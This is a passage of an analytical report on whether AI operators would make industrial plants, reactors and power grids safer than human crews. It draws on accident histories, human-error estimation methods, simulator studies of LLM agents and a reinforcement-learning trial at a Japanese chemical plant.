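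An AI operator that relied on the same documents might have missed the ice too. If it had recognised the ice, it could have reduced power or shut down the reactor earlier, but the warming line would still have been inadequate. Across the sample, errors outside operations make up 198 of the 270, or 73 per cent, and replacing the control-room crew would leave most of them in place. An AI operator would also introduce latent errors, because engineers have to choose its training data, connect its sensors and set its limits.

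Flawless operations might have prevented more than 27 per cent of the 37 events, because minor errors combine and removing one may stop the whole sequence. If none of the 20 or so events with an operations error would have happened without that error, the share prevented would have been 54 per cent. If the other errors were enough to cause every one of those events, it would have been zero. The study doesn't establish where between these limits the true share lies.

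Some of the active errors seem avoidable by software. Fourteen of the 50 concerned command and staff allocation. At Oconee, in South Carolina, staff at the hydroelectric station that supplied the plant's emergency power took actions that affected the supply without telling the reactor control room. A single program running both sites would have had that information, though separate programs from different suppliers might also have failed to share it.

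In 41 per cent of the events, plant staff had failed to act on warnings, trends or known faults. An advisory tool such as NIVA could help staff find a forgotten industry notice, but it would help less with the 12 errors in which they already knew of a fault and had not corrected it.

### Sixty accident reports

The Idaho study covers plants with conventional automation and no AI operators. *Risk Perception in Complex Systems* (Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan, 2025) compares accidents at such plants with accidents involving machine learning. It uses 30 reports on industrial process accidents from the US Chemical Safety Board and 30 on automated vehicle accidents from the National Transportation Safety Board, all published between 2017 and 2025. None of the industrial plants used AI. The vehicles ranged from partial automation, where a driver supervises, to high automation.

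The researchers built an extraction tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o and refined it on ten other reports. The tool filled in a standard form for each accident, including the trigger, the sensors, the human role and the type of failure. The first author checked the results against the original reports, and the two co-authors reviewed them. The researchers did not have two people code the reports independently, so the study does not measure how often another reader would have chosen a different category.

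Most of the process accidents began with faults inside the plant, such as worn equipment, drifting instruments or a chemical reaction, while most of the vehicle accidents began with something outside the vehicle, such as a pedestrian or another car. Wen and colleagues attribute 76.7 per cent of the process failures and 96.7 per cent of the vehicle failures to human-related causes, which they divide into procedural mistakes, over-reliance on automation, passive monitoring and confusion about what the automation was doing. The only other category in their table is late or missed maintenance, which is also people's work, so the table has no category for purely technical failures. In five of the vehicle cases, the AI had misread or overlooked something on the road, yet the table still assigns all 30 vehicle cases to people.

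Passive monitoring, in which the person is tired or has stopped paying attention, accounts for 36.7 per cent of the vehicle cases and 16.7 per cent of the process cases, and over-reliance accounts for 30 and 20 per cent respectively. People mostly supervised the vehicles but more often operated the plant equipment themselves, so these differences would be expected if people make fewer errors of action and more errors of attention when software takes control. This evidence is weak, though, because the groups also differ in training, speed and surroundings. The reports include no measure of exposure, such as plant-years or miles driven, so they cannot show which arrangement had the lower accident rate.

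The label "human error" can explain very little about an accident, as one industrial case shows. In 2019, an operator at a chemical plant added the wrong ingredient to a mixing tank. The reaction released hydrogen, which exploded and killed four employees. The drums of the two incompatible chemicals looked alike, and the plant had no working gas detector. An AI operator might have avoided the wrong drum if it could identify the contents. But once the reaction had begun, the AI would have had no hydrogen reading to act on, while the workers at least saw foam and fog.

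### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to let out steam because pressure in the reactor had risen. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

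A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut, but it was still open. The light going out meant only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Emergency pumps automatically began to replace the lost water. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the reactor's pressure steady, and cut back the pumps because they had been trained never to let the tank fill up. The level was misleading, because the open valve was at the top of the tank and water was rising towards it while steam formed elsewhere in the system. About half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

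Several earlier mistakes contributed to the crew's error. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and an engineer at the company that made the reactors had then urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island. Somebody had also left two valves shut on the backup water supply to the steam generators, and the crew took eight minutes to notice.

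An AI operator that read the light as the crew did and followed the same rule about the pressuriser would also have cut back the pumps. Practice on the manufacturer's simulator wouldn't have helped, because the simulator could not show the level rising while the pressure fell. The AI's one large advantage would have been that it could read all the alarms. More than 100 sounded in the first few minutes, too many for the crew to sort out. It could also have compared the reactor's pressure and temperature every second and noticed that the water was boiling. If its designers had told it above all to keep the water from boiling, it would probably have left the pumps on. But designers in 1979 would have had to see that preventing boiling mattered more than the level in the pressuriser, when their own training programme taught operators to put the level first.

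A simpler change, a lock that kept anyone from slowing the emergency pumps while the pressure was low, would have worked that night with either a human or an AI operator. The crew's misreading would then have done far less harm. In the risk formula, such a lock lowers b, the share of operator failures that also defeat the protection system. The drawback is that a crew sometimes has good reason to slow the pumps, and the lock would hinder them.

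### Chernobyl

On the night of 26 April 1986, the crew of Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The plan called for the reactor to produce at least 700 megawatts of heat. Electricity demand had delayed the test by about nine hours, and while the reactor ran at reduced power, it built up xenon, which absorbs neutrons. When the power fell almost to zero, the operators withdrew most of the control rods to raise it, but they reached only 200 megawatts and went ahead with the test anyway. They had blocked the automatic shutdown that the turbine's stopping would have triggered, so that they could repeat the test if it failed. The emergency cooling was also off, as the written test programme required.

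During the test, the flow of cooling water fell and more of the water turned to steam, which increases the power in this type of reactor. The crew pressed the emergency shutdown button. As the control rods started to enter the core, their graphite sections briefly increased the reaction at the bottom. The power surged and the reactor exploded. About 30 workers and firefighters died that night or in the following months.

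The first official account put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992, an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency revised that judgement to give much more weight to the design. Soviet specialists had seen the effect of the graphite sections in tests at another plant in 1983, but nobody had adequately warned the Chernobyl crew. Their instructions set a minimum number of rods in the core without explaining that the emergency shutdown depended on it, and the control room had no convenient display of how many there were. The group also concluded that switching off the emergency cooling had not affected the outcome.

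An AI operator might have done better in the hour before the test. With a firm rule against running below the minimum number of rods, it would have refused to raise the power after the collapse. It would not have been tired, or afraid of damaging its career by defying the senior engineer who wanted the test finished. But an AI operator that put his orders above a limit nobody had explained would have carried on, as the crew did. Designers would have had to decide in advance which orders it could refuse.

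By the last minute at Chernobyl, a better operator could have done little. Given what the crew knew, pressing the shutdown button was correct, and an AI operator would have learned to do the same from any simulator that left out the effect of the control rods' graphite tips. Leaving the automatic shutdown connected may not have prevented the accident either, because it would have inserted the same rods into the same core.

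### Fukushima Daini

Operators have also prevented accidents that equipment alone would not have stopped. Fukushima Daini is a four-reactor plant on the Japanese coast, about 12 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, where three cores melted in March 2011. The earthquake on 11 March automatically shut down all four Daini reactors. The tsunami then flooded the seawater pumps that removed decay heat, and three reactors lost that cooling. One power line from outside survived, so the control rooms still had light and working instruments.

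The crews kept water flowing into the reactors, first with steam-driven pumps and later with a system normally used for other purposes. This kept the fuel covered but did not remove the heat from the buildings, where the pressure kept rising. The site superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, sent people out to inspect the damage despite aftershocks and tsunami warnings, then ordered replacement motors and cable. About 200 workers laid some nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand in little more than a day, to connect the pumps to the parts of the site that still had power. When the pressure at Unit 1 began to rise faster than expected, Masuda changed the plan to restore that reactor's cooling first. Its cooling returned early on 14 March, and by the next day all four reactors were cold and stable.

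The staff had no procedure for rewiring the site in this way. An AI operator could have managed the water supply and might have predicted sooner which reactor would run out of time first, but it could not have carried the cable. A plant that replaced only its control-room crew would still have had most of the people who carried it, but a plant built to run with almost nobody on site would not. Even Daini would have had far fewer workers on site if the earthquake had struck at night instead of on a Friday afternoon. IMarEST's *Common misunderstandings about the human element* adds that removing a person from a system also removes part of its error checking. At Daini, for instance, the engineers who watched the pressure gave Masuda a reason to change his plan.

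The rescue also depended on luck. Staff at Daiichi improvised too, connecting car batteries to dead instruments, but the plant had lost nearly all its electricity and they could not save three of the reactors. The two plants show that people can improvise safety measures that nobody had planned, but not how often those measures work.

### The rescues that nobody counts

The operators' success at Fukushima Daini is well known because it happened near the disaster at Fukushima Daiichi. Most successful interventions leave little trace. If the crew at Diablo Canyon notices pressure rising in the condenser and reduces power in time, they record it in a log. If they are too slow and the reactor shuts down automatically, the plant has to report the shutdown to the NRC. The public record therefore shows the protection system's successes much better than the operators'.

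Research on human error has the same gap. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, reviewed several hundred publications and found that most empirical work on human error in industry relied solely on reports of accidents and other incidents. The Idaho study deliberately left out what people did well, though the NRC report notes that the operating crews brought every event to a successful end. In the process accidents that Wen and colleagues examined, human intervention fully worked in only two of 30 cases. This low figure is unsurprising, because when an intervention works early enough, there is usually no accident to investigate.

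Accident reports leave out the disturbances that crews handled safely, which can greatly distort a comparison with AI. In an invented example, crews face 1,000 dangerous disturbances and handle 990 of them, a failure rate of 1 per cent. An investigator who reads only the ten accident reports finds that the crew failed every time. An AI operator that failed on 2 per cent of the same disturbances would double the number of accidents, but the investigator might expect it to be a great improvement.

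The 37 nuclear events give a rough check, because the researchers chose them for their risk and not for their outcome. Crews succeeded in all 37. Even if the events had been independent and equally difficult, this result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That limit is too high to test the invented human error probability of 1 per cent in the risk formula, let alone a lower one. Some events also demanded little of the crew, as when staff found standby equipment out of order before anyone needed it.

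Counts of successful interventions are rare, but NASA researchers attempted one for airliners in 2019. They used an estimate that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about a fifth of normal flights, and compared this with the number of accidents attributed to human error. They calculated that pilots intervene successfully more than 100,000 times for each such accident. The comparison is a useful corrective, but it overstates what pilots prevent, because most malfunctions would not have led to a crash without intervention. The number of accidents attributed to human error also depends on the same kind of disputed percentage as the claim about nuclear and chemical plants.

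A proper count of the accidents that operators prevent would require judging what would have happened without each intervention. Plants could collect some of the evidence by logging each disturbance that a crew corrected and rerunning it on a simulator with no operator action. Such a log would record how many disturbances people handled successfully, as well as how many they did not. Engineers could also give the same disturbances to an AI operator.

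## Simulator experiments with human crews, automation and AI agents

Accident records don't show how many faults operators handled correctly. Simulator experiments can show both successes and failures, because researchers choose which faults to present. Researchers have tested licensed nuclear crews this way for decades, and they now also test AI agents in simulated plants and power grids. Both people and AI often fail on deliberately difficult faults. The experiments do not yet show which would fail less often, because they set different tasks and counted different kinds of failure.

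### How analysts estimate a crew's chance of error

Most risk assessments take their human error probabilities from tables and judgement. The best-known tables are those of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann described in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. An analyst splits a job into small steps and looks up a basic error probability for each one. For example, an operator who ticks off the items on a short written checklist has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of skipping any one item. The analyst then adjusts the probabilities for conditions such as stress and combines them in a tree similar to the event trees used for equipment.

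THERP also accounts for colleagues making related mistakes. Suppose an operator misreads a gauge once in 100 readings and an equally reliable colleague checks each one. If their errors are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000 readings. THERP has five levels of dependence between people. At the "high" level, if the operator errs, the chance that the colleague also errs is (1 + 0.01) / 2, or about 50 per cent. Both are then wrong about once in 200 readings, so the check only halves the risk.

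For diagnosis, THERP relies mainly on time. Its standard curve puts the chance that a crew has not diagnosed a fault at 1 in 10 ten minutes after a clear alarm, 1 in 100 after twenty minutes, 1 in 1,000 after half an hour and 1 in 10,000 after an hour. The crew at Three Mile Island took more than two hours to deal with the stuck valve. The curve makes such a delay look almost impossible because its standard values do not allow for a light that misleads the whole crew.

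A simpler method, SPAR-H, makes such conditions explicit. Researchers in Idaho published it for the NRC in 2005. It starts from nominal values of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action, then multiplies them by factors for eight conditions, including time, stress, complexity, training and the quality of the instruments. High stress doubles the probability of a wrong diagnosis, moderate complexity doubles it again, and misleading instruments multiply it by 50. For a crew facing all three, the result is 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more conditions make matters worse, SPAR-H therefore uses

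adjusted probability = N × M / [N × (M − 1) + 1]

where N is the nominal value and M is the product of the multipliers. With N at 0.01 and M at 200, the answer is 0.67. An analyst who did not know that an instrument could mislead the crew would leave out the factor of 50 and get 0.04. The crew and the fault are the same in both calculations, so an estimate of this kind depends heavily on whether the analyst has already found the latent error.

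Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEAM-SimHRA* that THERP, SPAR-H and their successors have a deeper flaw, which is that they describe one operator doing a predefined task, while the crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl failed as teams. At Chernobyl, for example, pressure from a senior engineer passed down through the shift and silenced doubts. THERP's levels of dependence cover part of this, but they reduce all interaction between two people to a single number that the analyst has to choose.

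### Fourteen crews at Halden

The International HRA (human reliability analysis) Empirical Study compared such estimates with the performance of real crews. Fourteen licensed crews worked through emergencies in a full-scale control-room simulator at Halden, Norway. About a dozen teams of analysts, using different methods, predicted beforehand how likely the crews were to fail at particular tasks.

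In one pair of scenarios, a tube broke inside a steam generator and let radioactive water from the reactor into the steam system. The crew had to work out which steam generator was leaking and isolate it. In the simple version, radiation alarms pointed to the leak, and 13 of the 14 crews isolated the generator within the 20-minute limit. In the difficult version, a steam pipe also broke and the usual radiation signals were missing. Seven of the 14 crews missed the 25-minute limit.

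Later in the difficult version, the crews faced a fault much like the one at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stayed partly open after they had tried to close it. For seven crews the indicator wrongly showed the valve as closed, and none of them shut the backup valve within five minutes. For the other seven the indicator correctly showed it as open, and all of them shut the backup valve in time. The crews had the same training, and the difference came from the faulty indicator. The p in the risk formula therefore describes an operator in a particular control room facing a particular fault.

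The Halden researchers set time limits so that they could score the crews, and a crew could miss a limit without damaging the reactor. A crew that took 26 minutes to isolate the leak counted as a failure. These failure rates are therefore much higher than the chance that a crew would let such an event become an accident.

The analysts' predictions were only moderately good. Most methods could broadly separate easy tasks from hard ones, but their probabilities for the same task differed widely, and they tended to underestimate the chance of error on the hardest tasks. Teams using the same method also sometimes disagreed, which led to a follow-up study with American crews. A human error probability taken from a table is therefore an uncertain benchmark for an AI operator, and it is least certain for the misleading faults that matter most.

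Fourteen crews are also too few to measure a low error rate. If none of 14 crews fails at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Researchers have tried to get larger samples from operators' required simulator training. In the NRC's SACADA database, instructors record how well crews met each training objective and what made the situation difficult. HuREX, a Korean project, counts the errors in simulator sessions and the opportunities for each kind of error. Both can give failure rates per demand, but only for faults that instructors thought of, and crews in training expect something to go wrong.

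### Crews that supervise automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic paper on supervising automation, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they consider operators unreliable, but leave operators the tasks they do not know how to automate. Operators then have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they do not use. Somebody who has not been controlling the plant also needs time to work out what state it is in. Because operators usually take over when something unusual has happened, they may need more skill than before, even though they get less practice. Bainbridge also argued that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

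Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested part of this argument in 2014 by combining the results of 18 experiments. While the automation worked, people with more of it performed better and had less to do. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and understood less of what was going on. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm from failure was clearest once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. At Diablo Canyon, this would be the step from forecasting that the condenser will reach its limit to recommending a cut in power.

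Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned in 2020 whether the lumberjack effect applied to complex workplaces. Many of the earlier experiments used simplified laboratory tasks. They tested professional operators in a realistic nuclear simulator with different degrees of automation and did not find the effect. Wickens, Onnasch and others replied that the experiment was not a proper test of it. Professional operators may well resist the effect, since they train for failures and work in teams, but a null result from a small group of crews cannot rule it out.

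The lumberjack effect would not necessarily make more automation more dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI operator fails on one demand in 1,000 and its supervisor misses 50 per cent of the failures. Together they fail once in 2,000 demands. Suppose a better AI then fails only once in 2,000 demands, but the supervisor has grown less attentive and misses 90 per cent of its failures. Together they now fail about once in 2,200 demands, so the plant is slightly safer, although weaker supervision has cancelled most of the improvement. If the supervisor had missed only 10 per cent of failures at first, a rise to 90 per cent would have made the pair more than four times as likely to fail, even with the better AI.

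The automation in this research mostly followed rules or scripts set by the experimenters and did not use machine learning. When conventional automation fails, it often switches itself off or stops responding, so the operator knows that something is wrong. An AI operator could keep issuing plausible commands based on a wrong assessment of the plant, and a supervisor would find these failures harder to notice.

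Replacing switches and dials with screens also changes the errors people make. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, report that the percentage attributed to human error fell from 49 to 41 after this change, but that new errors appeared, such as losing track of which mode a system is in. As with the accident records, the smaller share does not prove that human errors became less frequent.

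### Operators who accept bad advice

An AI that only advises operators does not require them to take control suddenly, but automation bias can still lead them to accept its mistakes. Most controlled experiments on this bias come from medicine and aviation. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews them for the nuclear industry and identifies two kinds of error: errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite contradictory evidence.

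In a randomised study that Stein cites, clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding an explanation to the biased advice only reduced the loss to 9.1 points. In several other studies, computer advice made people change a correct answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases.

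These figures give a rough break-even point. If good advice adds 4.4 points and bad advice takes away 11.3, the advice has to be good in at least 72 per cent of cases to help on balance. If good advice adds only 2.9 points, the threshold is 80 per cent. An AI adviser at a power plant would probably exceed either threshold easily on ordinary days. But emergencies differ more from its training data, so its bad advice could be concentrated in the cases where an error is most dangerous.

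Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In cockpit simulators, pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert did so. In another experiment, teams were no better than individuals at handling problems that the automation had failed to flag. This suggests that a second operator may be a weaker safeguard than it appears, as in THERP's example of high dependence. Training helps more when people experience the automation failing than when an instructor only warns them that it might. People who felt personally accountable were also less likely to act on false alerts or miss problems the automation had not flagged.

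Stein writes mainly about engineers who review safety documents, and doctors and pilots may not behave like reactor crews. But the same bias would weaken a common design for AI advice. NuHF-Claw, for example, combines a language model that supports operators with a computer model of the operator's workload and attention. When the estimated risk of human error passes a threshold, the system restricts what the AI may do and requires a person's approval. Xiao and colleagues claim that the system limited unsafe recommendations in tests on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. However, it requires human approval when its model predicts that the human is most likely to make a mistake.

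### AI agents in a simulated chemical plant

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) write in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that process plants still rely heavily on their operators to recover from faults. An LLM agent is a program that lets a large language model use tools and issue commands. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested how well such agents could take over the operators' work of recovering from faults. Their simulated plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. It has the same three layers as Diablo Canyon. Eight conventional controllers make small corrections, the agent does the operator's job, and 11 automatic interlocks serve as the protection system.

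When a statistical monitor or an alarm detects a problem, the agent receives a list of likely faults and relevant facts about the plant. The language model can then issue up to three commands, such as changing a target temperature, reducing the feed or starting a standby pump. It cannot change or bypass the interlocks. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios with one, two or three faults. Without an agent or a human operator, the plant stopped in 18 of them.

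The experiment compared five ways of checking the model's commands. The first tested only whether the plant could carry out the command. The second had the language model review its own proposal. The third simulated the next 30 minutes on an exact copy of the plant. The fourth applied fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure, and the fifth combined these rules with a simulation. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped.

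| Model | No further check | Review by same model | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding at new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Every agent did better than no intervention, and the checks made the most difference for the agents that did worst without them. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so a gap of one or two stops could easily be due to chance. The two GPT-5 nano rows also differ in how the system diagnosed faults and gave feedback. The rules may have helped Llama partly by prompting it to produce a usable command. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama issued no command without a further check, but with the rules it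 started the standby pump within two and a half minutes.

Asking a model to review its own commands led to more stops for Llama, and for GPT-5 nano when it decided repeatedly. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the proposal and the review may share errors. In THERP's terms, the reviewer is highly dependent on the operator whose work it checks. In some cases the reviewer also did harm by rejecting good commands.

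In one scenario, an agent's mistake made the plant shut down sooner. Liquid was leaking from a drum that feeds the distillation column. A GPT-5 nano agent working without the simulation check lowered the drum's target level, so the controllers drew off even more liquid. The plant shut down after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes with no agent. With the check, the agent instead reduced the feed and cut the demand on the drum, which kept enough liquid in it until the leak ended.

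The agents often identified a fault correctly and then chose the wrong response. At the first detection, GPT-5 nano ranked a true fault first in 15 of the 20 scenarios, and the larger GPT-5 mini did so in 18. Vyas and Mercangöz retested both models on six scenarios that had gone badly, with extra information such as an operating manual. In several trials, both models kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a drum that was already draining. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) argues for this reason that tests should score the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. Its framework, which supplied the fixed rules in the chemical plant experiment, also counts waiting, checking an instrument or calling for help as correct when the evidence is poor.

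The agents should be compared with a better baseline than doing nothing. In eight of the 18 scenarios that ended in a stop, a pump had failed and the agents could generally recover by starting the standby pump. A fixed rule that does the same might have prevented many of these stops without any AI. Vyas and Mercangöz did not test such a rule, so their results don't show how much the language model adds to conventional automation.

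Nearly every agent failed in each of seven other scenarios. Four of these involved a loss of cooling to the condenser, a more severe version of the kelp problem at Diablo Canyon. An analysis found no single permitted command that would have kept the plant within its limits. A combination of commands might have worked, but in such a case an orderly shutdown may be the operator's best choice, and a score based only on avoiding stops gives no credit for it.

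Vyas and Mercangöz also paused the simulated plant while the agent was deciding. A failed pump at the top of the column stopped the plant in just under seven minutes. GPT-5 nano took an average of eight seconds to decide without further checks and about two minutes with the simulation check. On the hardware they used, Mistral 7B took 6 minutes 45 seconds with the simulation check, which would have used up almost all the available time in a plant that kept running. *OperAItor* therefore overstates what the slower agents could do in practice. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a design that hands control to the safety system if the agents have not found a safe plan within a time limit.

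Most importantly, the test counted plant stops, which are outages. The interlocks measured the true state of the plant even when a faulty sensor misled the ordinary controllers, and the agents could not disable the interlocks. This is a sensible design for a real plant, but it removes two of the main ways an operator's failure can defeat the protection system. The results therefore provide some evidence about p, the chance of failing to handle a disturbance, but very little about b, the share of those failures that protection would not stop.

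### AI agents in power-grid studies

Grid operators also need to know in advance which faults would be dangerous. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a standard model of a grid with 39 connection points. Out of 1,035 possible pairs of lines or transformers, the agents had to find the 20 that would cause the most damage if both parts failed together. Each agent could check only 80 pairs with an exact calculation.

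OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best of the language models, finding 30 per cent of the 20 worst pairs on average, though its results varied widely between versions of the grid. A simple script that checked the pairs carrying the most power before the failure found 52 per cent. Random choice found 8 per cent. Of three smaller models, Qwen3.5 found 8 per cent and Mistral-Nemo about 1 per cent. Command-R found 13 per cent but usually failed to submit its report, so only 2 per cent counted.

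The agents could also adjust the output of power stations to reduce the damage. A script that did this reduced the average severity of the worst cases by 7.7 per cent, but none of the language models attempted it. Unlike the chemical plant experiment, this one included conventional automation as a baseline, and it outperformed the models. The agents could have called the same ranking tool that the successful script used, so their weakness was partly in choosing tools. The calculation left out voltage problems, and a fuller grid model might favour a different script.

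The agents did better on other tasks. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) gave three Anthropic models a computer model of a solar plant that failed all eight of its quality tests. The agents could change only four controller settings and had five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 repaired the plant model in all ten runs, usually at the first attempt, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

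The second task in that benchmark was to rank ten short circuits by how badly they would disturb the grid, simulate the worst three and try out remedies. GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the task in all ten runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine each, Haiku 4.5 in seven and a small Qwen model in none. Completing a run means only that the agent went through every stage without breaking the rules. Its ranking could still be poor, and Zhang and colleagues score that separately.

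*PowerBench* (2026), which tests agents on questions about power equipment, points to a weakness like the one in the chemical plant. Several leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with questions about several. Many of the failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed. In Perrow's terms, the models had trouble with interactions between parts, as human crews do.

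These are all engineering studies that people normally do at a desk. A mistake in one could become a latent error, for example if it led a grid operator to prepare for the wrong pair of failures, but none of these tests involved running a grid from minute to minute.

### AI that imitates crews

Some researchers use language models to simulate human operators rather than replace them. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, three agents play a senior, a middle-ranking and a junior member of a control-room crew. The program feeds them the events of Three Mile Island or Chernobyl in order, and they discuss what to do. Such a simulation could be useful if it predicted human errors in situations that no real crew has faced, which would require the agents to make the same mistakes as people.

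The simulated Three Mile Island crew took an average of 134.8 minutes to reach the right decision, close to the 138 minutes that Xiao and colleagues give for the real crew. The delay partly reflects information about the accident already built into the program, because a further agent watches the discussion and secretly corrects the others when they depart from history, for instance by recovering too early. On broader tests of realistic crew behaviour, the simulation passed 43.5 per cent for Three Mile Island and 52.6 per cent for Chernobyl. These results do not measure how well an AI would have run either reactor.

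*A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that read about a nuclear emergency, list the safety systems that have to work and recommend what the operators should do. The agents learn from a stored set of earlier right and wrong answers. The paper claims accuracy of up to 100 per cent, as marked by experts, on incidents that the agents had not seen before. But the agents wrote their recommendations without running a reactor simulation, so the marks don't measure whether the agents would have acted in time or noticed that a pump had not started. In a trial on a physical test loop, a language model advised people during a single start-up, which is too little data to give an error rate.

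### Comparing AI agents with licensed crews

None of these experiments put an AI operator and a licensed crew through the same faults, so their results can't be compared directly. Half the crews at Halden were too slow in the difficult steam generator scenario, while the best agents in the chemical plant experiment let the plant stop in only five of 20 scenarios. But the Halden researchers had designed their scenario to mislead people and timed the crews while the plant kept running. The chemical plant simulation paused while the agents decided what to do, and many of its faults had a simple remedy. The agents could easily have done worse than the crews if the two groups had swapped tests.

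Vyas and Mercangöz say that people could use their simulator too, and that a fair comparison would need to give people and AI the same information and time. But a real crew can send a colleague to look at a pump, so restricting it to the instruments would remove one of its advantages. The crew would also need training if the plant was unfamiliar, and an AI operator would need connections to whatever the crew normally sees and hears. Researchers would have to run some scenarios with the protection system impaired, or they would learn only about outages, not major accidents.

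Human crews and AI models would also fail in different patterns. When seven of 14 crews miss a time limit, the other seven have shown that people can meet it, and a plant's staff can learn from them. Copies of one AI model are much more alike than crews are. The locally run models in *OperAItor* used a setting that removes most of the randomness from their answers, so a model that mishandled a leak once would probably do so again, at every plant that used it. Running it 1,000 times on the same scenario would give much less information than testing 1,000 different crews. Researchers would need to vary the faults, starting conditions and instrument readings to find out how often it fails.

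The human crews would face too few faults for the experiment to measure low failure rates precisely. Fourteen crews that each faced 20 faults would provide 280 demands. If crews fail on 1 per cent of such demands, they would fail about three times, and crews ten times better would probably not fail at all. Difficult faults, on which crews fail a tenth or half of the time, would reveal any difference between crews and AI in far fewer trials. However, converting the result into an accident rate would then require an estimate of how often real plants produce faults that difficult.

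## Field trials and operating records of automated systems

Simulators leave out much of what goes wrong at a real plant, such as drifting instruments, bad weather and half-finished maintenance. A few AI systems have controlled real equipment, though only for narrow tasks or short periods. The longest records come from trains run by conventional automation, and the largest record of an AI operator comes from driverless taxis. The taxis crash much less often than human drivers do. But in each of these cases other things changed along with the driver, and a reactor or a power grid lacks some of the advantages that the taxis and trains had.

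### A distillation column in Japan

ENEOS Materials owns a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that belonged to JSR Corporation until 2022. A distillation column there separates liquids by their boiling points to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers ran most of the plant but could not manage this column well, partly because rain or snow could quickly disrupt it. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

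An AI operator took over those two valves in January 2022. JSR and the automation company Yokogawa had trained it on a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a score for the results and gradually chooses high-scoring actions more often. Engineers had checked its choices against past data from the plant. Operators had then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering the ones they accepted by hand before it controlled the valves directly. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the AI ran the column for 35 days (840 hours) and that the product met its specifications throughout.

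Fixed limits on what the AI could do to the valves protected the column, as did the plant's alarms and automatic interlocks, which stayed on. Operators could also switch the AI off and return to the ordinary controls. This arrangement is the middle degree of replacement, in which software acts under human supervision.

Engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but the same model still worked when the trial resumed, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the system had coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year and had used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. An ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa users' conference that by 2026 the system had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. All of these results come from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa, which sells the system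 and sponsored Control Global's article.

At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the AI makes about 3,400 adjustments in 35 days, which is reasonable evidence that it can do the routine job but very weak evidence about major accidents. Even four years without a major accident cannot, on their own, rule out a true rate as high as one every 16 months at the 95 per cent confidence level, though nobody expects the column to be that dangerous.

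The companies' accounts omit two more useful figures: how often the fixed limits overrode the AI and how often an interlock had to act, compared with the years of manual control. Yokogawa claims that safety improved because operators no longer make manual inputs and so cannot get them wrong. This is plausible, but it is based on reasoning rather than measurement. ENEOS also deliberately chose a task with a clear objective and plenty of data, and left alone the conventional controllers that already worked well.

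### A language model running an air-handling plant

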